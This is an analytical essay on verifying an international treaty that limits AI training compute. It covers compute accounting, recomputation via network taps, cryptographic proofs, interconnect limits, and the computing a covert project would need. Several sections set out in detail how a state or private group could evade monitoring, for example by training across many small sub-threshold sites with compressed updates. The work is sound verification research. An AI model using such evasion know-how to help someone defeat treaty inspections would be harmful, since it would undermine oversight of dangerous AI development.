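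Inspectors have the simplest job if declared chips may only run existing models, as most would under the draft by Scher and colleagues. They can then check each model against an approved list and treat any large-scale training as a violation. Under Plan A, they would also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as models gain more ability from computing done after training. Reinforcement learning already blurs that line because it consists largely of inference. An approved model might also be capable enough to do forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that inspectors would then have to check what people use the model for, and that they could have high confidence in their findings only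 if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means comparing the work a data centre could have done with the work its owner declared. A site with 100,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. Suppose inspectors re-run some of the declared jobs and conclude that all the declared jobs needed 2.3 million chip-hours. The missing 100,000 chip-hours equal about 4,200 chips working all day. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but so might undeclared work.

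Counting the chips is easier than estimating how much computing each should have done. If inspectors believe that a job can reach at most 40% utilisation when 50% is achievable, they will overestimate the chips it needs by a quarter. A fifth of the chips assigned to the job could then be used for something else without the accounts showing it. Baker and colleagues list estimating achievable utilisation among the unsolved research problems.

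Electricity meters offer a rough check from outside the data centre. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warned that such measurements might reveal only large violations. Newer proposals use more evidence. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya would use detailed records to reconstruct how busy each part of the hardware was, then compare this with the text the models generated or the training they completed. Cankaya reports that other researchers are working on the method but have not yet published.

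The online analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that more than 95% of the computation in monitored data centres must be accounted for, on the grounds that a developer might have about 5% of its computing in secret data centres anyway, so a similar amount of misuse inside the monitored ones would add little. For China, 5% of 30 million chips is 1.5 million, the top of the central range for hidden chips in 2029. The same threshold that is tolerable for China would be useless for the United States, where 5% is 8.4 million chips, far more than anyone expects a covert project to hide.

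### Recomputing a random sample

Inspectors can check declared inference by rerunning some of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable into and out of a data centre. Each device computes hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner stores the data.

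Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data inside a secure facility. Computers there rerun the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. The inspectors learn whether the two match but don't see the customer's conversation or the model's weights.

Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables, give each government a copy of what the other's devices send, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya regards this as essential, because nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

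The sampling itself is cheap. Suppose that inspectors check a share s of all outputs at random, and that k outputs are false, meaning that the declared model did not produce them from the declared input. Each false output escapes with probability 1 − s, so the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − s)^k.

| False outputs (k) | Chance that all escape if inspectors check 1 in 1,000 | Chance that all escape if inspectors check 1 in 1 million |
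|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 37% |
| 3 million | practically zero | 5% |
| 10 million | practically zero | 0.005% |

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a problem if 0.1% of the records were false, however large the data centre. The number of checks needed therefore hardly grows with the legal stock of chips if inspectors can tolerate a fixed percentage of false records. If the limit is instead a fixed number of chips, they must check more as the stock grows.

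Cankaya's working paper uses an example fleet of 200,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100) that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Three million false answers would be 0.018% of that total, or one day's work for about 35 GPUs. Inspectors who checked one answer in a million would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the false answers. Even if each check took 1,000 times as much computing as the original answer, checking would use only 0.1% of the fleet's computing.

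These figures assume that the sample is unpredictable, that forbidden work produces false outputs of ordinary size, and that checks always recognise false outputs. If checks recognised only half of them, the chance that a one-in-1,000 sample would detect none of 3,000 false outputs would rise from 5% to 22%. Sampling also provides no information about chips that produced no recorded output, so it can't replace compute accounting.

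Exact recomputation is difficult because AI chips round numbers in ways that depend on how they group the work, so a second run may differ slightly from the first. If inspectors tolerate small differences, some traffic remains unexplained. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining weakness of their design. They think better records and deterministic software, which gives identical results each time, could remove much of it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

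Accidental faults will also cause mismatches. In the example fleet, checking one request in a million means 17,000 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 failed by accident, inspectors would face one or two false alarms a day. A government would soon wreck the treaty if it treated every alarm as cheating, but it would have no deterrent if it dismissed them all. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them.

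### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner of a model prove that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data it used. It would remove the need to take private data into an inspection facility. The usual objection is that generating such a proof takes far more computing than the original work, but this seems less of an obstacle if only a random sample of the work has to be proved.

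Cankaya's calculation starts from a published test in which one A100, an older Nvidia chip, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At that speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to check one request in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

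Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computing for a model 100 times larger, so the same assurance would take 0.5% of the fleet. This estimate extrapolates a trend from much smaller models, and longer requests would presumably take more computing. The proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, and nobody has yet made efficient proofs that reproduce that rounding exactly. Most current proof systems also require the owner to publish the model's architecture, though not its weights.

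Proving facts about training is harder still. Earlier systems handled inference or light adjustments to a model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the method can extend to the largest training runs, but their argument is still far from a working inspection system.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into separate pieces of work and that frontier training cannot. A data centre could therefore show that it isn't doing frontier training by proving that its work is separated, without disclosing its secrets. If the argument is right, the test would work even against training methods designed to defeat it, whereas most other ways of distinguishing training from inference depend on how developers train today.

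### Limits on data flow

Many servers training one model together must keep exchanging the adjustments that each has calculated, while servers answering customers' requests (inference) can work almost independently. Inspectors could therefore limit the data that passes between groups of chips to a level high enough for inference but far too low for ordinary training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested interconnect limits on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent an average of about 1 GB per second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kB per second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 MB per second, peaking at about 700 kB per second. Loading a model before use exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

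They also did the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It has 671 billion parameters, so one full set of adjustments takes about 1.3 TB. A training cluster might exchange such a set every ten seconds, but sending it once at 1 MB per second would take more than two weeks.

Developers can train with less communication, so this comparison overstates how well the limit would work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one such method, which reduced total traffic about a hundredfold, and their monitor still detected it easily. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful decentralised training run was only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Both findings are encouraging, but developers have had little reason to perfect these methods, and a treaty would give them one.

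Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company could install a basic version of the software in a couple of person-weeks. But that version runs on the owner's machines, so inspectors would have to trust the owner's figures. The test also used only small models and did not include reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that the limits may not be effective for it.

### How much slowdown is enough?

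One proposed target for Plan A is to make training on monitored chips about 1,000 times slower. It comes from the bottom of the planners' range for undeclared chips, 0.1% of the world's compute. If a covert project already has that 0.1%, unrestricted, there is little point in slowing the other 99.9% much further. The most computing that could go into forbidden training is roughly

undeclared chips + declared chips ÷ slowdown.

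The table applies this to a world stock of 200 million H100e.

| Slowdown on declared chips | Total if 200,000 chips are undeclared | Total if 1 million chips are undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20.2 million | 20.9 million |
| 100-fold | 2.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 1,000-fold | 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000-fold | 220,000 | 1.02 million |
| Complete prevention | 200,000 | 1 million |

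With a 1,000-fold slowdown, the declared chips contribute about as much as 200,000 undeclared ones. Stopping the declared chips' contribution entirely would then only halve the total if 200,000 chips are undeclared. If a million are undeclared, a slowdown of about 200-fold would make the two contributions equal. For China alone, with 30 million chips of which 1 million are undeclared, about 30-fold would be enough. The 1,000-fold target is therefore demanding, and it makes most sense if the search for undeclared chips has left very few unfound.

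The totals are upper limits because they assume that slowed chips worldwide could contribute to the same project. They also assume that the slowdown applies to whatever the cheat wants to do, which is doubtful for reinforcement learning.

Accounting errors can also be expressed as a slowdown. If 1% of declared chips escape the accounts but work at full speed, the effect is the same as slowing all of them 100-fold. Combining measures could therefore achieve more than either alone. Accounting that covers 95% of computation is equivalent to a 20-fold slowdown. If a limit on data flow also slowed the uncounted chips 100-fold, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest is plausible, the combined slowdown would be 2,000-fold. That holds only if the two measures fail independently, and nobody has tested them together.

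### What nobody has demonstrated

The table summarises the reported costs of each method and its state in 2026. One method is the memory wipe, in which inspectors fill a computer's memory with random data and check that all of it is there, so that no forbidden model can remain.

| Method | Reported cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | No published figure for a full system | Research in progress |
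| Recomputation using network taps | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device | Complete secure design not yet built or tested |
| Cryptographic proofs | By calculation, 0.05% to 0.5% of the fleet | Measured for models of 13 billion parameters, with no fleet-wide trial |
| Limits on data flow | A couple of person-weeks for basic software | Tested on four GPUs |
| Memory wipes | Tens of minutes for working memory, hours for storage drives | Early experiments |

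Cankaya's design goal is for a complete system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Chips with built-in guarantees might eventually work better, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the leading proposal as still at an early design stage, and existing chips would lack the feature.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives two alternatives to its accounting threshold: memory wipes every few minutes, or recomputation precise enough to leave less than 0.01% of output traffic unexplained. The author thinks meeting any one of the three would probably slow training substantially with today's methods, but knew of no prototype that met any of them. Memory wipes are the furthest from ready, because a single wipe takes longer than the proposed interval between wipes. In a later note, the author was more hopeful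 about recomputation and checks on memory, and expected prototypes within months.

No one has yet tested a complete monitoring system in a working data centre against a skilled team trying to defeat it. Network taps help only if all data passes through them, so the test would have to cover the guards and the building as well as the electronics. It would also have to run long enough to show how often honest operators trigger alarms.

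Engineers also lack an agreed limit to design for. Cankaya asks readers how much covert evasion would matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs. Without an answer, nobody can say whether an unexplained 0.1% is acceptable.

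## How many hidden training runs would it take?

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden H100e would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, six times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A stock of 500,000, the bottom of the central range for a deal in 2029, would perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Either stock could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within days. But developing a new model takes far more computing than its final training run, so dividing a year's FLOP by the size of one run greatly overstates how many new models a covert project could produce.

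### From chips to runs

The table gives the time each hidden stock would need for one run, if every chip worked on it.

| Hidden H100e | FLOP in a year | To pass 10^24 | To match GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | To match Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | To reach 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months | 4 years |
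| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 83 minutes | 29 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 28 minutes | 10 hours | 10 days | 3 months |

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, and estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI is fairly confident in its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, but calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. When Epoch AI has to infer training compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

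The last column is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is physically plausible, since the largest known data centre, at 1.5 million H100e, could complete such a run in three months, but it could still be too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining partly to a shortage of chips and partly to developers finding cheaper ways to improve their models. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs, which would take nearly five months at 40% utilisation. A covert project could use half as many chips for twice as long.

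Utilisation could easily be lower than 40%. Many Chinese developers use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and Epoch AI's researchers assume it reaches 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining. At 25%, all the times in the table would be 60% longer. But training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the times.

### What the final run leaves out

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

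Denain and Wu could check whether this was typical because two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Without the training of Hailuo, its family of video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

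These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that the final runs' share of FLOP would be higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently. But spending is the more useful measure for a covert project, because the project has a fixed supply of chip-hours and a developer's rental bill is roughly proportional to the chip-hours it uses.

The next table recalculates how often each stock could produce a run as large as Grok 4's if final runs used all the chip time, 23% of it (as at MiniMax) or 10% (as at OpenAI).

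| Hidden H100e | 100% of chip time | 23% of chip time | 10% of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One every 4 years | One every 17 years | One every 40 years |
| 100,000 | 2.5 a year | One every 21 months | One every 4 years |
| 500,000 | 13 a year | 2.9 a year | 1.3 a year |
| 1.5 million | 38 a year | 8.7 a year | 3.8 a year |

A covert project might need fewer experiments than OpenAI did, since it could copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train on. But Z.ai was also following the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and a covert project that went beyond published work would lose the advantage of copying.

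Even the corrected counts are somewhat artificial. Nobody needs to train 13 models the size of Grok 4 in a year, because anyone who has trained one can copy its weights for almost nothing. A project with that much computing would train a larger model, or use it for experiments and reinforcement learning.

The largest training runs will also have grown by the time anyone signs a treaty. Suppose that the parties sign at the start of 2029, three and a half years after Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, and a million hidden H100e would need 11 years to match one of them. If they grow only 2.25-fold a year, the rate at which the AI Futures Project expects the world's stock of chips to grow, they will reach 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the same million chips would need eight months. Neither size is absurd, because a company with 15 million H100e,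 the number that the planners' remarks about leading laboratories imply, could finish even the larger run in nine months. The uncertainty about growth is about as large as the central range for the hidden stock and the range for the share of experiments combined.

### Copying an old model or building a new one

Reproducing a known model takes the least computing. The project knows the run can succeed and may know most of the recipe, so it can skip much of the research. If it used as much computing on tests and false starts as on the final run (an assumption, since nobody publishes this figure for a copied model), 10,000 H100e could reproduce GPT-4 in four months, and 100,000 could reproduce Grok 4 in under ten months. A covert project could also download models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, instead of reproducing them.

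The MIRI draft lets existing models stay in use, so a copy of one would add little to what the world can already do. But it would give its owner a model that no inspector monitors and a starting point for further training.

A hidden run just over the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would use about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute, so with today's methods it would produce a model far weaker than those people could still use legally. To matter, a run would have to surpass the best model that existed when the treaty was signed. If that model had taken 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, training one with ten times as much compute would occupy 500,000 H100e for eight years, not counting any experiments.

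A run that long would probably be a mistake, because a rival that waited for better methods could start later and finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies a formula for the longest worthwhile run:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending),

where each term is a continuous yearly growth rate. With today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the MIRI draft hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which makes T about two years. For a project that can get neither new chips nor more money, only the software term remains. T is then two and a half years if methods improve by 50% a year, and 11 months if they keep improving threefold a year, which is Rahman's figure for recent progress. So 500,000 H100e could usefully put somewhere between 6 × 10^27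 and 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP into a single run, and the project would have to find any further gains in better methods.

A large training run can also fail, and a project with enough computing for only one cannot recover if it chooses the wrong settings. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, point out that developers normally do intermediate experiments and trial runs before training at a much larger scale, and that these take time however many chips are available. They suggest this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer, and much more human effort, than expected.

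A government would most fear a sustained programme, in which each model informs the next. The right comparison for such a programme is a whole laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If growth was steady within each year, OpenAI averaged about 210,000 in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. About half went to research and development in 2025, and a larger share in 2024, so the research programme ran on roughly 450,000 H100e in 2025 and between 110,000 and 210,000 the year before.

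A covert project has no customers to serve, so it could use all its computing for research. Commercial laboratories can't, because they also run models for users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on this and $4.1 billion on research computing. With 500,000 hidden chips, a covert project would have about as much research computing as OpenAI had in 2025. With 100,000 it would have a little less than OpenAI had in 2024, and with 10,000 about a fiftieth of what OpenAI had in 2025. I would treat only the two larger projects as potential frontier programmes, and only by the standards of those years. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while a hidden stock can only shrink unless the project has a secret supply of chips.

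### Training across many small sites

These calculations assume that the hidden chips can work together. Running 500,000 H100e in one place would take about 550 megawatts, at OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts each. A site that size is hard to disguise, so a cheat might spread the chips out.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. Large companies can link several distant data centres, or communities can pool smaller machines over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example of the first, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A state could do the same on a smaller scale, with ten sites of 50,000 chips each. A cheat could also use much smaller sites, each below the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e. A site at that limit draws about 20 kilowatts, roughly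 as much as 16 average American homes.

The sites would have to exchange their adjustments to the model over the internet, which would be slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

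A family of methods called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own data. It then sends only the total change since the last exchange, and the system combines the changes from all sites into a new shared model. Developers can also compress what each site sends by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the rest. The site saves the omitted part for a later exchange.

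*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind so far. An average of 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together cut the traffic by a factor of over 4,000. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, the figure was 82% for a model one-seventh the size.

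The finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The two models used different data, so the comparison isn't well controlled, but it is good evidence that slow connections did not ruin the training.

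The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, half the MIRI draft's limit and a thousandth of what Grok 4's training took. Even the smallest participants would have had to register under the draft, because each had eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100e going by the specifications Rahman gives for a closely related chip.

One broken machine can also hold up all the others in a training run. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) addresses this by having groups of chips train independently while a central program combines whatever updates have arrived, without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 16 independent groups kept 86% of the computing productive, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink and regrow around failures. The researchers simulated the failures and physically used only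 about a thousand chips. A covert project could use this method to keep a run going after losing a site to a power cut or an inspection.

### How far the small-site method could go

The published experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs, so any estimate for larger runs is an extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project to date, could have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A state with a hidden stock of chips would not have to rely on volunteers for them.

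Epoch AI notes that spreading training from one site to eight lowers efficiency as much as losing a third of the computing. If that pattern continues, training over 10,000 sites would take about six times as much FLOP as training in one place, so 160,000 H100e in groups of 16 would be equivalent to about 27,000 in a single data centre.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a more detailed simulation. It assumes sites within the draft's original limit, connections of 100 megabits per second and at most two years of training. The last column of the table gives Rahman's estimate of how much compute a developer would need to train an equally good model efficiently in one place.

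| Training compute | Comparable to | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit in the MIRI draft | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
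| 10^26 | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows that a project that spent $3.8 billion would get a model about as good as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could produce in an ordinary data centre. That is GPT-4's compute and one twenty-fourth of Grok 4's, so it doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that this method could produce models as capable as the current frontier. Small sites have little memory, so the project has to train a model that is too small on far too much data, about 50 times the efficient amount in the largest case. Rahman replies that the adjustment for this is too harsh when overtraining is moderate, since developers often choose it to make a model cheaper to run. That is fair for the first row or two, but the largest case goes well beyond moderate overtraining.

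The method also uses chips inefficiently. The largest case uses about 75,000 H100s for up to two years. The same chips in one building would perform 10^26 FLOP in 38 days at 40% utilisation.

These estimates depend on extrapolating the simulation's main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extends them by up to 300 times in size and 250 times in the number of copies. Compression in Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman first built the simulator, worked so much better than expected that Rahman raised the default setting from 16-fold to 150-fold. But the simulation may make cheating look easier than it would be, because it gives the cheat an unlimited supply of good training data and assumes that all sites finish each round together.

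Connection speed affects the cost most when connections are slow. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second, $31 million at 100 and $13 million at 1,000. But inspectors could hardly keep a cheater on a slow connection, since a site with several hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips can afford a fast one. Rahman calculates that each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American household's upload speed of 57, so the volume of traffic alone would not give the site away.

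### The new memory limit

The MIRI draft already banned training across small sites by counting chips as one cluster if they work together over a network. The rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors who found one small site would have to prove that it was working with others, and its owner could deny it.

The original definition also measured only processing power. Fifty A100s have slightly less processing power than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 GB of fast memory compared with 1,280 GB, so they can hold a much larger model. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second test, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory must also register, whatever its processing power.

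According to the post, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper gives the same figure for sites but a smaller increase in cost, roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. That would raise the cost from $31 million to about $46 million and the number of sites from 34 to 170. The extra money would not deter a state, or even a large company. The extra sites are a bigger burden, because technicians have to install and maintain the chips at each one, and any of those technicians could report it.

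The new test mainly affects runs in Rahman's table from about 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, where the cheapest designs use chips with more memory than H100s. It has less effect on the 10^24 FLOP run and the two largest runs, because their cheapest designs already use groups of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory and so stay within the limit. Two such sites, costing $1.6 million, could still break the draft's central prohibition.

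A government that can hide 100,000 chips on a few military bases has little reason to spread them over 6,000 rented rooms and lose most of their value. Very small sites make more sense for a company or private group that has money but no protected place to put a data centre. With $46 million and 170 sites, such a group could hope to train a model with about a third of GPT-4's training compute in two years.

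## How much hidden reinforcement learning would it take?

A covert project that starts from an existing model can skip pretraining and use its chips for reinforcement learning (RL). The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. Post-training normally means any training after pretraining, but the draft also applies the term to all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights that no treaty could recall, so the lower limit is meant only to prevent large changes to them.

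### Why RL differs from pretraining

RL works by comparing a model's better and worse attempts at a problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. The starting model must therefore succeed occasionally. But it already has the language and general knowledge that took so much compute to learn in pretraining, so improving a narrow skill can take very little.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths by training it on about 1.6 million attempts at maths problems. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so the run used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, even if every attempt reached the maximum length. That is less than a third of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s could complete the run in about three weeks at 10% utilisation.

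Utilisation is low in RL because much of the chip time goes to generating attempts, and a chip generating text mostly waits for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for RL in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, well below their range for pretraining. A given number of FLOP therefore takes more chip time in RL than in pretraining.

Counting chips in H100e can also understate how much RL they can do. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has about 15% of an H100's processing power but is 20% faster at inference, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The H20s in China's legal stock at the end of 2025 count as about 220,000 H100e, but they could generate attempts about as fast as 1.8 million H100s. MIRI's new memory limit helps because each H20 has 96 GB of memory, so an unmonitored room can now hold only 13 of them, down from 107 under the original rule.

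### What developers have spent on RL

DeepSeek surprised many American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the RL for R1-Zero, an early version, took 100,000 H800 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. That would cost $150,000 to $300,000 at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. Ten thousand hidden H100e could repeat that training in ten hours.

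R1-Zero's RL would have been close to MIRI's lower limit. Its starting model, DeepSeek-V3, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 3.75% of that is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But if the 3.75% refers to chip time, the chips did less arithmetic than this. At 10% utilisation, they would have performed 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the draft treaty would allow with approval.

Developers have since used far more. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

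Cursor, which makes programming software, has published the clearest figures for 2026. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released later in the year, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL.

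| Model | RL as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | About 1% | Ord's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 3.75% | Reported chip-hours |
| OpenAI o3, 2025 | Perhaps 10% or more | Ord's 1% multiplied by the reported increase |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | Over 100% | Company statement, covering all post-training |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | Up to about 570% | 85% divided by 15%, including further pretraining on code |

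The last two rows are upper limits for RL, because neither company figure separates it from other training. Both figures also describe a specialised product. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can say what share of training RL takes up in their newest models, but that share seems to be growing. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL.

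### How much capability RL adds

OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, according to chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. If so, 18 months of progress at a leading laboratory came from post-training alone. This is the best evidence that a treaty limiting only pretraining would fail. However, it comes from outside analysts, and OpenAI had thousands of skilled staff and a great deal of data as well as chips.

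Cursor's position was closer to a covert project's, because it started with Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone could download. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the resulting model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of programming agents. Cursor credits more complex training tasks and new methods as well as more compute (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). If we assume, only for a sense of scale, that Kimi K2.5 took about as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's extra training took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 170 times MIRI's post-training limit, and 100,000 H100e could do it in about three weeks at 10% utilisation.

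Khatri and colleagues offer the most careful measurements of how gains grow with compute. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, including one run of 100,000, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths. The share of problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, B was about 2. A run with a third of M would achieve 10% of the possible gain, one with three times M would achieve 90%, and one with ten times M, 99%. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a ninefold range of compute, after which more chips add very little.

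Changing the numerical precision of one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger starting model beat the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. A covert project that reached a plateau would therefore need a better method or a better model rather than more chips.

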